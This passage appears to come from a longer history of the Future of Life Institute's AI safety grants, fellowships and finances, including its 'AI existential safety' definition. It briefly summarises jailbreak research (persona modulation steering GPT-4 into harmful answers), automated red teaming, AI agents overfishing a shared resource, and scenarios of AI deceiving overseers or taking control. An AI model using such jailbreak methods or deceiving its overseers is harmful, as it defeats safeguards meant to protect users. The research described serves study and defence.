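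In his proposal, he promised a book-length work with policy recommendations. The Future of Life Institute lists a symposium paper, *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2016), and nine events at which he spoke, including two blockchain workshops. The paper clearly describes the problem and the planned research, but it does not explain how a court should decide the chemical case.

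Michael Webb, then a doctoral student in economics at Stanford, received $76,318 to study taxation during the transition to full automation. He started from a conflict between supporting the unemployed and rewarding the people whose work produces new technology. In a hypothetical economy of 100 adults, where each produces $100,000 a year if employed and receives $40,000 if not, supporting 10 unemployed people would require a tax of about 4% on the other 90. With 60 unemployed, the remaining 40 would have to pay 60%, which could discourage them from working on further automation.

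The example leaves out the income that machines would produce for their owners, which a government could also tax. Webb hoped to find a path of taxes and subsidies that avoided the conflict. FLI lists no publication from the project. He later became known for *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, in which he compared the wording of patents with job descriptions and found that AI, unlike earlier software and robots, was aimed mostly at highly skilled work. This finding concerns which jobs are exposed to AI and does not answer the question about taxes.

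Two other grants produced studies of particular professions. Michael Wellman of Michigan received $200,000 to study trading programs, which buy and sell faster than people can react. He and Uday Rajan wrote about the ethical issues these programs raise, treating finance as an early test of how to regulate autonomous systems. Michael Wooldridge received $125,000 for work towards a code of ethics for AI researchers. His colleague Paula Boddington wrote two of the papers on FLI's list, one about why ethical codes for AI differ from those in other fields.

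### Fault trees and workshops

Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, received $100,000 to analyse how superintelligent AI could cause a catastrophe. He used fault trees, diagrams that engineers draw to trace an accident back to the single causes or combinations of causes that could produce it.

Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Seth Baum*, described the main steps that would lead to harm from superintelligence. It would have to be possible, and people would have to build it and lose control of it. It would also have to be harmful by design or become harmful later, with nothing deterring it.

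The numbers in this example are invented. If the first three steps have probabilities of 80%, 50% and 30%, the chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 12%. If the chance of a harmful design is 10% and the chance of harmful behaviour developing later is 20%, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%. If the chance that nothing deters the machine is 50%, the overall probability is 0.12 × 0.28 × 0.5, or about 1.7%.

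The tree is most useful for comparing remedies, which an analyst can do without believing the total. Eliminating harmful designs would lower the total only to 1.2%, because a machine could still become harmful later, while halving the chance of losing control would lower it to 0.8%.

The obvious objection is that nobody knows the probabilities. Fault trees work well for aircraft because engineers can test the parts. Baum had no accident records to use because, as he conceded, computers have "never taken over the world and killed everyone before". Halving all five factors in the example would make the total 32 times smaller.

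Baum led the project with Anthony Barrett, according to Baum's curriculum vitae. Its most likely academic result is their paper on pathways to a superintelligence catastrophe, which appears on the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* page. FLI instead lists two papers by their collaborator Roman Yampolskiy, including one on how someone might deliberately create a malevolent AI. In 2016 the team also had a document of about 100 pages that it hoped to turn into a book.

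Owen Cotton-Barratt's $119,670 project used a model to decide which safety research to fund first. Money should go to direct work on safety if superhuman AI is near, but training researchers may be better if it is distant. By June 2016 he had concluded that his model should also separate futures in which one group gains a decisive lead from those in which nobody does. FLI lists no paper from this project.

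Wendell Wallach, whose $180,000 grant was classed as education, planned three workshops at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute in New York State. He thought that engineers, lawyers and ethicists were duplicating one another's work because they seldom met. Twenty-five people attended the first workshop, in April 2016, including representatives of the US Office of Naval Research and the World Economic Forum. Two of its four chairs, Stuart Russell and Bart Selman, already had FLI grants. The second, planned for that autumn, was a better test of his idea because he invited scientists who had not worked on the problem before.

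### When an AI race needs safety rules

The Anh Han of Teesside University received $224,747 in 2018 to model competition between AI developers. He published the main model with Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts in *To Regulate or Not* (2020). The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that earn more become more common because others copy them.

Two companies race for a prize, and each chooses to work safely or unsafely. An unsafe company is s times as fast, but with probability r it suffers a disaster and loses everything. The full model also includes smaller earnings during the race, the cost of precautions and the chance of getting caught, but when the race is short and the prize is large, the prize determines the result.

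Suppose the prize is worth 100 and a safe company takes ten months to win it. An unsafe company takes five, so s is 2. Earnings in the model are monthly averages. Two safe companies share the prize and earn 5 each. If only one company is safe, it earns nothing and its unsafe competitor earns 20 × (1 − r). Two unsafe companies earn 10 × (1 − r) each.

| Chance of disaster | Both safe, each earns | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe, each earns | What companies tend to do |
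|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5 | 14 | 7 | Work unsafely |
| 60% | 5 | 8 | 4 | Work unsafely |
| 90% | 5 | 2 | 1 | Work safely |

Safety rules help in the middle row. Each company does better by being unsafe whatever the other does, so each ends up with 4 when it could have had 5. A fine of slightly more than 4 a month would make safety the better choice for both.

At 90%, safe behaviour spreads without a rule, because a company that is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe competitor earns 2.5 on average by working safely and 1.5 by working unsafely. At 30%, a rule would make the companies poorer, since two safe companies earn 5 each and two unsafe ones earn 7.

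In general, rules are needed when r is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s). For s = 2, that is between 50% and about 83%. A greater speed advantage raises both limits. For long races, Han and his colleagues also found conditions in which encouraging companies to take more risk would be better.

This last conclusion depends heavily on which harms the model includes. In the model, a disaster costs the unsafe company its own earnings but does not hurt the competitor or anyone else. If the risk of disaster were 30% and a disaster also did damage worth 100 a month to the public, letting companies work unsafely would clearly be a mistake. The model is good at showing why competitors may all cut corners when none of them benefits, but it is a much weaker argument against regulating AI that could harm people outside the race.

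In a second paper, *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2021), the group compared punishments with rewards. Punishment could slow harmless innovation when the risk was low, while rewarding safe companies avoided this problem in several cases. However, somebody has to pay for the rewards and be able to tell which companies are safe.

### Open Philanthropy's doubts

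In 2017, after a brief review, Open Philanthropy judged that it would probably not have wanted to fund the first round's six policy and strategy projects directly. It also thought it somewhat likely that at least some of them would have happened anyway. It did not name the six, and it had low confidence in its view because it had not studied them in depth.

Its later grants make this judgement look too pessimistic about the organisations involved. Around the same time, it gave FHI $1,995,425 in general support, which its partner foundation, Good Ventures, recorded as mainly for reserves and new staff. It later funded FHI's Governance of AI Program as part of a larger set of grants, according to Good Ventures. It also later funded AI Impacts.

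These later grants do not prove that Open Philanthropy was wrong about the original projects. A funder can reject a plan for a policy centre and still want to support the centre's staff. The centre also did not produce the policies it had promised. It is also reasonable to ask whether FHI would have done the work anyway, since it already employed Bostrom, Ord and Armstrong.

That argument is less convincing for AI Impacts, which had needed money urgently and received less from FLI than almost any other project. Its surveys let researchers track expert opinion over several years. Open Philanthropy judged the grants after only a year and a half, before Grace and her colleagues had published the first survey and before GovAI had taken that name.

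## What counts as "AI existential safety" research?

In 2021 FLI returned to funding technical research, this time with Vitalik Buterin's money. It had called the subject "robust and beneficial AI" in 2015 and AGI safety in 2018. It now used the term "AI existential safety" and wrote a definition that applicants' research had to fit.

### FLI's definition

The Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* defines an existential catastrophe as one that "permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential". Its only example is human extinction, but the wording covers more. A worldwide dictatorship that used AI to stay in power forever would probably count, even if nobody died. A war that killed a billion people would not count if civilisation later recovered. Reviewers also have to judge what humanity's potential is, and they may disagree.

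FLI accepts two kinds of research. The first is analysis of the most probable ways AI could cause such a catastrophe, and of what research would make one less likely. A researcher might list technical problems worth solving, or find a measurable property that makes AI systems more dangerous. Arguing that an existing list of problems is misguided also counts.

The second is technical research that could, if it succeeded, help reduce the risk to "extremely low levels". FLI gives these examples:

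- interpretability and verification, to the extent that they help people judge whether a system might cause a catastrophe in unfamiliar situations
- objectives that give a system no incentive to deceive its overseers or amass resources
- mathematical descriptions of advanced AI, to the extent that they help people predict and prevent catastrophes
- protection of advanced AI against cyberattacks
- solutions to problems that the first kind of research has identified, or benchmarks for them

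Most of these topics appeared in the 2015 research priorities document. The law, economics and education that FLI also funded that year are missing.

Research on preventing smaller harms, such as car crashes or racial bias in predictions of who will reoffend, does not automatically qualify. Neither does research that makes AI more competent in general. Either can still qualify as part of "a coherent plan for generalizing and applying" the work to existential risk.

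The definition has hardly changed. The version in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) has the same two kinds of research, examples and exclusions. FLI has since added a sentence calling work on smaller harms "valuable" but outside the fellowship's scope, which softens the wording without changing who is excluded.

FLI also uses the term more loosely. Its *AI Existential Safety Community* is a directory of researchers who want AI to be "safe, ethical, and beneficial", wording close to FLI's in 2015. The directory includes Adrian Weller, who won a grant that year, and Anca Dragan, a co-author of the CIRL paper.

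### Where the term came from

FLI probably took the term "AI existential safety" from Andrew Critch, a researcher at Stuart Russell's centre in Berkeley, and David Krueger, then at the Mila institute in Montreal. Their 2020 report, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, assessed how 29 areas of AI research might help prevent human extinction. FLI interviewed Critch about the report that year, before launching the fellowships.

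In the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch explained why he wanted a new term. "AI safety" had become respectable around 2015 and 2016, and people who worried about extinction had started using it as a euphemism. This led some of them to claim that stopping self-driving cars from crashing was not really AI safety. Critch thought it plainly was. He uses "AI safety" to cover harms of every size and "existential safety" for an extreme special case.

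Critch and Krueger limited the term to extinction because people can more easily agree on whether humans still exist than on whether some other outcome is equally bad. Later that year, Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020) widened it to risks "comparable to or greater than human extinction" in moral significance. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the field, adopted this wording.

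FLI's threshold is closer to Nick Bostrom's older definition of existential risk, which also refers to lost potential. FLI can therefore fund a study of how AI might make a dictatorship permanent, which would fall outside the definition in ARCHES.

Critch also distinguished existential safety from alignment, which usually means getting an AI system to do what a particular person or institution wants. Suppose 100 companies each have a perfectly aligned system. Each system finds a process that earns its owner $5 million and does $10 million of damage, spread evenly over the 100 companies. The owner bears only $100,000 of that damage, so it approves the process. If every company does the same, each gains $5 million and loses $10 million.

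Critch compared this problem to pollution and thought extinction would most likely happen in a similar way. Machines can work without the air, water and narrow range of temperatures that people need, so an economy of machines could damage the conditions for human life and keep running.

Paul Christiano, whose work on human feedback FLI had briefly supported, replied to Critch that alignment was a direct way to reduce the risk. He argued that if developers can control what their systems try to do, very capable systems are less likely to do things that nobody wants. He added that firms and governments could also use aligned systems, which might help people negotiate. Critch answered that he now expected existential failure to come more often from other problems than from systems misaligned with their users.

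The two positions are compatible, since a world of misaligned systems would also be dangerous, but they lead to different funding priorities. Krueger has continued to develop the societal argument. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he, Jan Kulveit and others argued that people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power.

### Five test cases

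The five proposals below are invented. FLI preferred work relevant to much more capable AI in its 2015 call and required a connection to AGI in its 2018 call.

| Proposal | 2015 call | 2018 call | Definition since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting a language model | Eligible | Eligible if it would help with AGI | Passes if it helps predict catastrophic behaviour |
| Fairness in lending | Eligible, but low priority | Fails | Fails without a wider plan |
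| Robustness of a self-driving car | Eligible | Doubtful | Fails without a wider plan |
| Verifying a treaty on computing power | Eligible as policy research | Passes if the treaty concerns AGI | Technical work passes |
| Modelling conflict between AI systems | Eligible | Passes if it concerns AGI | Passes if the conflict could be catastrophic |

**Interpretability.** Suppose a researcher looks for the internal signals that appear when a language model misleads its user, then checks whether they also appear in situations new to the model. This project easily qualifies, because FLI lists deception of human overseers as an example of dangerous behaviour. Using the same tools to find out why a shopping assistant recommends the wrong shoes would not automatically qualify. Critch gave interpretability 8 out of 10 for helpfulness to existential safety, the joint highest of the ten areas he scored.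 He thought its most important use might be to help rival companies and countries understand one another's AI systems well enough to cooperate.

A proposal for a program that stops a bank from rejecting applicants because of their race addresses a serious harm, but not an existential one. It resembles an example that FLI excludes, about predicting reoffending, so it does not qualify unless the researcher has a plan for using the results more widely.

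Critch would be more sympathetic. He gave fairness 6 out of 10, partly because it makes computer scientists think about values that serve a whole society. He also argued that it is unfair to put all of humanity at risk without giving everyone a say. When researchers show that a company can meet a public demand, such as fair treatment, the company finds it harder to claim that doing so is impossible.

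Daniel Filan, another commenter on the post, warned that not every such demand is good. Established companies sometimes influence regulation to burden their competitors. Critch's argument therefore supports fairness research that would help people govern powerful AI, but does not make every lending project relevant to extinction.

FLI says that preventing self-driving car collisions does not qualify by itself. A project could still qualify if it used the cars to test a general way for AI systems to recognize unfamiliar conditions and stop. The researcher would have to explain why the method should work for much more capable systems, which must meet a far higher standard. Critch calculated that people need to be about 99.99994% sure that each use of AI will avoid a disaster to be just 55% sure that a million uses all will.

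The 2015 priorities document recommended self-driving cars as a test-bed, so this proposal would have fitted the first round well. It might also have won in 2018, since several of that year's winning abstracts had no obvious connection to AGI.

Critch rated research on robustness to new conditions only 1 out of 10. He assumed that a company releases a product once it is reliable enough, so better research brings the release forward without making the product safer. Christiano disagreed, arguing that if a company releases a product once its reliability and speed together are good enough, progress on reliability should make the product more reliable, though slower. Christiano's model seems more realistic for products whose makers can choose how much risk to accept, while Critch's fits products that must meet a fixed legal standard.

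Suppose two governments agree to limit the computing power used to train AI. Verification here means checking that they keep the agreement, rather than proving that software meets its specification. An engineer who designs a tamper-resistant record of how chips are used would qualify, because this is technical research that could reduce existential risk. A lawyer who studies inspectors' rights to enter data centres has a weaker case, because FLI's first category covers analysis of risks and research priorities, and its second covers only technical research. The earlier calls did not have this problem, and in 2018 FLI funded Allan Dafoe's project, which included ways to verify agreements on AI.

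**Conflict between AI systems.** A mathematical model of how two countries' military AI systems might escalate a crisis would qualify, because it could help people predict a catastrophe. A model of two programs bidding for advertising space probably would not. ARCHES strongly supports research on conflict between AI systems, since much of the paper concerns many AI systems serving many people. But a project's topic alone is a poor guide to whether it reduces risk. Critch gave the training of interacting AI systems only 2 out of 10, because he feared that companies would mostly use it to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines, and that machines might learn to cooperate and leave people out.

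### The case for a narrow definition

FLI had warned applicants since 2015 against repackaging ordinary AI research to win its money. Under the new definition, an applicant who works on lending can no longer just promise that AI will be more beneficial. She has to name a catastrophe, explain how it might happen, and show how her method would help prevent it, and reviewers can question each step.

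This makes relabelling harder but not impossible. The machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks and three colleagues wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) for academics, many of whom would have been unreceptive to a full discussion of existential risk. He and a co-author later presented many of the same research areas as ways to reduce that risk. This wasn't dishonest, but it shows how easily a good writer can present the same research with or without mentioning existential risk. Critch noticed that someone who thinks existential risk is ridiculous can also read *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the agendas behind the 2018 call, without difficulty.

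A narrow definition can also direct money to work that nobody else will fund. Critch argued that companies such as Uber and Google would never neglect robustness, because they cannot sell unreliable products. He expected them to neglect problems that are hard, unprofitable and nobody's responsibility, such as getting AI systems from many organisations to cooperate. This is a good reason for a charity to avoid funding ordinary product safety. But FLI's definition does not mention neglect, so it also covers interpretability research that companies might fund themselves.

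### The case against it

Critch, who wanted the separate term, also warned against using it to set researchers against one another. He said that getting angry at people for discussing unfair loans instead of extinction makes it harder for computer scientists to face their field's harmful effects at all. For decades, applicants for public money had described only the benefits of their research, and people worried about any kind of harm shared an interest in changing that.

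Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh made a related case in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of mostly peer-reviewed research. They found a large body of practical safety work on existing systems. They warned that tying AI safety to existential risk could exclude the people who do that work, mislead the public about the field, and create resistance among those who doubt predictions of such risk.

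FLI can reply, in part, that it calls its subject "existential safety" and does not claim that nothing else is AI safety. But this reply is weaker because FLI has changed its scope. It supported work on liability and jobs in 2015, but its technical fellowships no longer cover that work, and researchers who entered the field through such topics may reasonably feel less welcome.

Governments have narrowed the term too, for different reasons. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Some people who worry about extinction complain that researchers who test today's chatbots often end up improving a product while believing they are reducing existential risk. FLI's demand for a coherent plan is a sensible response, since it makes researchers explain how their work would reduce that risk.

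The hardest objection to answer is that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe have no sound basis, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Human extinction has never happened, so there are no past cases to count, and experts' guesses differ enormously. Critch tried to avoid the problem by writing for readers who put the risk at 30%, 1% or much less, as long as they thought it worth studying.

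That is enough to justify some research, but FLI sets a higher standard by referring to the "most probable" routes to catastrophe. A reviewer who shares Christiano's view would favour work on controlling individual systems, while one who shares Critch's might prefer work on how many systems interact. Neither can settle the disagreement with data, so which proposals win may depend on who is on the panel.

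## What did Vitalik Buterin's donation pay for?

Vitalik Buterin's 2021 gift was many times larger than the $10 million Elon Musk had pledged, and it came without conditions. FLI spent only a small part of it on fellowships for 21 young researchers and grants to organisations that FLI itself chose.

### From tokens to an endowment

The developers of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency, sent Buterin a huge quantity of it that he had not asked for, and in 2021 he gave much of it away. McGregor, Lau and Mukherji (2021), in *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India's COVID-19 crisis?*, reported that he had sent more than 50 trillion coins, along with other tokens, to a Covid relief fund for India. That donation was worth about $1.2 billion on paper.

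Buterin's gift to FLI was separate. InfluenceWatch's online profile, *Future of Life Institute*, values it at $665.8 million. Intellispect's summary of the charity's finances, also titled *Future of Life Institute*, lists total revenue of $549.5 million for 2021. FLI had four employees at the end of that year.

The $116 million gap may be a loss on the sale of the tokens. A large holder of a thinly traded coin cannot sell everything at the quoted price, because each sale pushes the price down. For example, if someone sells a million tokens quoted at $1 in ten equal batches, and the price falls 5% after each batch, the sales bring in about $800,000 instead of $1 million. If FLI recorded the gift at its value on arrival and then sold at lower prices, its revenue for the year would be lower than the value of the gift. But neither figure shows how much cash FLI received.

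Very little of the money is on FLI's balance sheet now. The figures below come from its *2023 financial statement*, its *2024 FLI Audited Financials* and, for 2025, its *Financial Statements*.

| Year | Donations received | Net assets at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $21,898 | $11,577,504 |
| 2023 | $4,874,714 | $1,207,675 |
| 2024 | $21,136,620 | $5,088,435 |
| 2025 | $45,234,659 | $4,277,841 |

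FLI earned $4.4 million in dividends and interest in 2022. At a 2% return, earning that much would take about $218 million invested for a full year, so FLI probably held far more during the year than the $11.6 million it had left at the end. Almost all its 2025 income, $45.2 million, came from the Lightcone Foundation, a non-profit whose board includes FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre. FLI says it covered its 2025 deficit from "funds functioning as an endowment". The most likely explanation is that FLI moved most of Buterin's money to related organisations, which now pay it out as needed, though the accounts do not show where Lightcone got its money.

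FLI spent roughly $80 million from 2023 to 2025, about 15% of its 2021 revenue. The AI safety programme it announced after the gift was worth $25 million, less than 5% of that revenue.

### What a fellow receives

The PhD fellowship is for people about to start a doctorate on AI existential safety, and for current students who would otherwise have no funding to work on it. For the last deadline, 21 November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) offered tuition and fees for five years, with a possible extension, and a stipend of $40,000 a year at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada. It also offered $10,000 for research expenses such as travel and computing. Oregon State University's notice to its students, *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026*, lists the stipend as "up to $40,000", which suggests that FLI pays a university's normal rate when that is lower.

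New students can use a fellowship only if they also win a place at a university, so FLI refunds shortlisted applicants the fees for applying to up to five doctoral programmes. *AI Existential Safety Fellowships*, an announcement of an earlier call, described the scheme as open to people of any nationality.

Postdoctoral fellows receive $80,000 a year and the same research fund, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships*. The *FLI July 2022 Newsletter* explained that their funding lasts three years, but that FLI renews it each year only if their progress reports are satisfactory. Applicants must first find a mentor, usually a professor, who promises in writing to support their research, according to Harvard University's notice for its researchers, *Future of Life Institute*.

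FLI runs both fellowships with the Beneficial AI Foundation, which FLI's accounts list as a related organisation. Open Philanthropy, an outside funder, had its own fellowship, and when someone won both in 2022, each funder paid half. So at least some of the first fellows would probably have had funding without FLI.

The fellowship restricts where fellows can work afterwards without giving up pay. If, within two years of finishing, they join a company that is racing to build AGI and is not pushing for strong binding regulation, they must donate half their gross pay, including any bonus or stock options, to a charity that they and FLI agree on. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as such companies. It believes that moving to one of them from a fellowship is "a net negative for humanity", even if the job is on a safety team.

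FLI says it wants a research community free from financial conflicts of interest. The rule makes it easier for a fellow to criticise those companies, because the fellow is unlikely to get a well-paid job there anyway. But it also discourages safety researchers from taking jobs that would let them study the most advanced systems from the inside. Whether the rule does more good than harm depends on how much a safety team can change a company's behaviour, and people in the field disagree about this.

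### The 21 fellows

CoinDesk (2022) reported that the first fellows were announced that July and quoted Buterin thanking the Shiba Inu community, "whose cryptocurrency made these fellowships possible". The Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) names eight PhD students and one postdoctoral researcher in that class, which is still the largest.

| Class | PhD fellows | Postdoctoral fellows |
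|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8 | 1 |
| 2023 | 3 | 1 |
| 2024 | 2 | 2 |
| 2025 | 2 | 0 |
| 2026 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 4 |

The two new PhD fellows in 2026 are Joie Zhang at the University of Washington and Lisa Thiergart at Oxford. FLI's page now also lists Yawen Duan in the class of 2026, at Oxford. The table counts Duan under 2023 because FLI's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) announced the award, and in August 2026 FLI still listed Duan under 2023, at Cambridge. The new entry probably reflects a change of university.

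A third of all the fellows are connected with Berkeley, which already had the field's best-known academic group. Six of the 17 PhD fellows are listed there, three at Oxford, two at Stanford, and one each at Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Washington, Cambridge, ETH Zurich and Toronto. The first postdoctoral fellow, Nisan Stiennon, studied the mathematical foundations of agents at Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), also at Berkeley.

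FLI lists 15 papers from the PhD programme but does not classify fellows by subject. Judging by their titles, five papers are about attacks on language models and defences against them, four are about moral and political values, two are about cooperation between AI systems, two are about how models work internally, and two are broad surveys. Almost all the papers concern large language models, whereas only two of the 37 project summaries in 2015 mentioned deep learning.

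The list gives little information about the fellows as a group because it covers only five of the 17, and 11 of its 15 papers come from the laboratory of one of those five, Zhijing Jin. FLI lists no papers by its postdoctoral fellows.

### What they found

Stephen Casper of MIT worked on red teaming, in which researchers try to make a system misbehave before someone else does. Automated red teaming usually starts with a program that can already recognise bad answers. Casper and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Explore, Establish, Exploit* that this limits the value of red teaming, because a developer with such a program can use it to block those answers.

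The researchers first collected a wide range of statements from GPT-3, one of OpenAI's early language models. People labelled 20,000 statements as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither, and the researchers trained a classifier on the labels. They then trained a second program to write prompts, rewarding it when GPT-3 gave replies that the classifier rated as false. The method found kinds of prompt that led GPT-3 to make false statements. However, it can find only falsehoods that the labellers could recognise, so it would probably treat a false claim about an obscure disease as "neither" and miss it.

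Casper also contributed to a study of "persona modulation" (Shah and colleagues, 2023), in which one AI model writes instructions that steer another into playing a character likely to comply with harmful requests. GPT-4 gave harmful answers 0.23% of the time without the technique and 42.5% with it. Prompts developed on GPT-4 also worked on models from other developers. Companies have since replaced all these models, so the percentages are out of date, but the study showed that an attacker could automate work that had taken people much trial and error.

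Three fellows, Casper, Xin Cynthia Chen and Usman Anwar, co-wrote *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) with many others, including several earlier grantees and their colleagues, such as Dorsa Sadigh and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. The survey separates problems that developers could fix within the method from those that need a different approach. Careless ratings are fixable because a company can train its raters better. The second group includes a problem Paul Christiano had raised in his 2015 FLI proposal, that people cannot reliably evaluate work that is too difficult for them.

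Jin's group studied how language models behave towards one another. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) had five AI agents share a lake that could hold 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents decided how much to catch and discussed it, and the remaining fish then doubled, up to the lake's limit. If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 tons are left and the lake refills. If each takes 12 tons, the stock falls to 80 tons after the first month and 40 after the second, which is less than the 60 tons they would need for the third month's catch.

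Most models overfished. Even the best model made the resource last the full year in fewer than 54% of runs across the lake and two similar situations. The agents did better when they could talk, and when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), a later paper from the group, used a game in which players can contribute to a shared fund or keep their money and still benefit from what others contribute. Some models trained to reason at length contributed less than ordinary ones. These are simple games with invented stakes, but the results are evidence against the hope that better reasoning alone will make AI systems cooperate better.

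In *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024), Ortu, Jin and colleagues examined the inner workings of a model that was given a false statement, such as that Google developed the iPhone, and then had to complete the same sentence. The model could either repeat the false statement or recall the true one. The researchers traced this choice to a small number of components, and adjusting a few of them made the model much more likely to give the true answer. This is closer to the interpretability work described in FLI's definition, though repeating a planted falsehood is very different from deceiving overseers.

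FLI's list is weak evidence that the fellowship paid for all this. Jin's 11 papers appear under her laboratory's name, and several date from 2025, when other funders may have supported the students who did much of the work. Another of her papers, on how language models judge exceptions to moral rules, came out in 2022, the year she won the fellowship, so she probably started it before the award. Duan's only listed paper is a survey of AI alignment with many authors.

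Jin is now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. She is the only fellow whose later post appears on FLI's page, although FLI writes that its fellows have been "joining leading institutions". Five-year funding that began in 2022 would end in 2027, so it is early to judge where the fellows will go. FLI will not accept applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders the programme, and it has not said when it will decide.

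### A student or a project

Many of the 2015 projects ran for three years at about $60,000 a year, or $180,000 in total. A five-year PhD fellowship costs more, with the stipend and research fund coming to $210,000 before tuition. Open Philanthropy expected to pay about $1 million over five years for the four students in its 2021 class, or $250,000 each. At that price, FLI's 17 PhD fellowships would cost $4.25 million. Four postdoctoral fellowships lasting the full three years would add $1 million, bringing the total to about a fifth of the $25 million programme.

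A student hired on a project grant normally works on the question the professor promised to study. A fellow has her own funding, so she can change her question or her supervisor without asking the professor to give up part of a grant. FLI does not control her results, but her work must still fit its definition of existential safety.

This freedom was valuable in 2022, when a student who had planned to study game-playing programs could turn to chatbots after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. The holder of a three-year project grant would have had to explain to the funder why the original plan no longer mattered. A project grant is still better when a funder wants a specific question answered or the work needs several people. A fellow's $10,000 also buys very little computing. FLI's fellows have more choice than its 2015 grantees over what they study, but less over where they work next,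 because of the rule on company jobs.

### Direct grants to organisations

FLI gave more money to established organisations than to fellows. In 2023 it reported ordinary income of about $625,000 and spent $16.3 million, covering the difference from the endowment. Its annual report lists 16 direct grants for that year, totalling $8,588,000.

| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| FAR AI | General support for neglected AI safety research | $1,858,000 |
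| Alignment Research Center | Testing AI models for dangerous abilities | $1,401,000 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | General support for a British think tank on extreme risks | $769,000 |
| University of California, Berkeley | Training graduate students in AI policy | $600,000 |
| Center for Humane Technology | AI policy and shared messaging | $500,000 |
| AI Objectives Institute | Two projects on people's opinions and values | $500,000 |
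| Redwood Research | General support for alignment research | $500,000 |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | Services for CHAI | $481,000 |
| University of Chicago | Courses and fellowships on existential risk | $380,000 |
| The Future Society | General support for AI governance | $365,000 |
| Ought | General support for AI-assisted reasoning | $358,000 |
| Foresight Institute | Work on hopeful futures and technology maps | $290,000 |
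| Oxford China Policy Lab | General support for work on US–China risks | $252,000 |
| AI Impacts | General support for forecasting | $162,000 |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Public assemblies on AI | $150,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | General support | $22,000 |

Slightly more than half of this money went to technical work at FAR AI, the Alignment Research Center, Redwood, Ought and CHAI. In its first round, FLI had backed the people behind three of the recipients. Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, Russell led CHAI, and AI Impacts was Katja Grace's project. The Alignment Research Center's grant was 28 times the $50,000 Christiano received in 2015. The three organisations received this money without a new competition.

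The grant to the Alignment Research Center may have been the most important. It supported a new team that tested whether advanced models had dangerous abilities, partly so that companies could make commitments based on the results. The team soon became an independent organisation, METR, whose measurements of AI systems are now among the most widely cited. FLI was one of several supporters, so it deserves only part of the credit.

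FLI accepted no unsolicited requests for such grants, but applicants may have been able to reach it through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of AI Impacts*, an entry in a database of grants, lists the $162,000 under a 2023 round of that fund, alongside $179,000 from Jaan Tallinn. Organisations apply to the fund, and several advisers independently estimate how much good each additional sum would do. An adviser may, for example, judge that giving two groups $100,000 each would do more good than giving one of them $200,000. A computer combines these estimates into recommendations, and the donors make the final decisions.

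If FLI chose most of its 2023 grants this way, the process was more open than its rules suggest, and outside advisers had a large influence on the decisions. The database entry confirms this method for only one grant. Amounts such as $1,401,000 and $22,000 look more like calculated figures than sums an applicant would request, but they are only weak evidence that FLI chose other grants the same way.

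The five grants in FLI's selection for 2022, which total $3,733,685, raise sharper questions about independence. The largest, $1,113,685, went to Wise Ancestors, which stores and sequences the genes of threatened species, work with no obvious connection to AI. Aguirre was on its board by 2025, but the accounts do not show whether he was when FLI made the grant. Another $1 million went to CSER, which Tallinn, an FLI board member, had co-founded. CSER was a natural choice for a funder concerned with extreme risks, but without a published competition, outsiders cannot compare it with the alternatives. FLI has an internal conflict-of-interest policy that applies to all its directors.

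Direct grants have grown since. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) called the field underfunded and cited "significant potential" to expand FLI's grantmaking. FLI gave charitable organisations $26.7 million in 2025, four times the total for the 2015 round.

### Buterin's criticism

Buterin has become critical of what his gift supports. Malwa (2026) reported in March that he had backed FLI for its broad plan to reduce existential risks. He believes the institute has since turned to aggressive political and cultural campaigning about AI, which he fears could be authoritarian, fragile and counterproductive. He also argues that strategies built mainly on regulation concentrate power and are easy to evade. He still praised some of FLI's recent work, including a "pro-human AI" declaration with supporters from across the political spectrum.

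FLI says on its finances page that the gift was unconditional and that Buterin has "no formal or informal role" in its decisions. It says its staff develop its policy positions and its five directors check that they fit its mission. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks FLI must obey Buterin, and a charity that changed course whenever its largest donor objected would hardly be independent. But it does not address his argument that the campaigning may do harm.

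FLI's accounts partly support his view. It spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications in 2025, more than all 21 fellowships are likely to cost over their full terms. Grants to charities still made up 58% of its spending, but such grants also fund work other than research. In 2023, for example, FLI gave the Center for Humane Technology $500,000 for policy work and "messaging cohesion" among people worried about existential risk from AI.

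## What did the later calls fund besides technical research?

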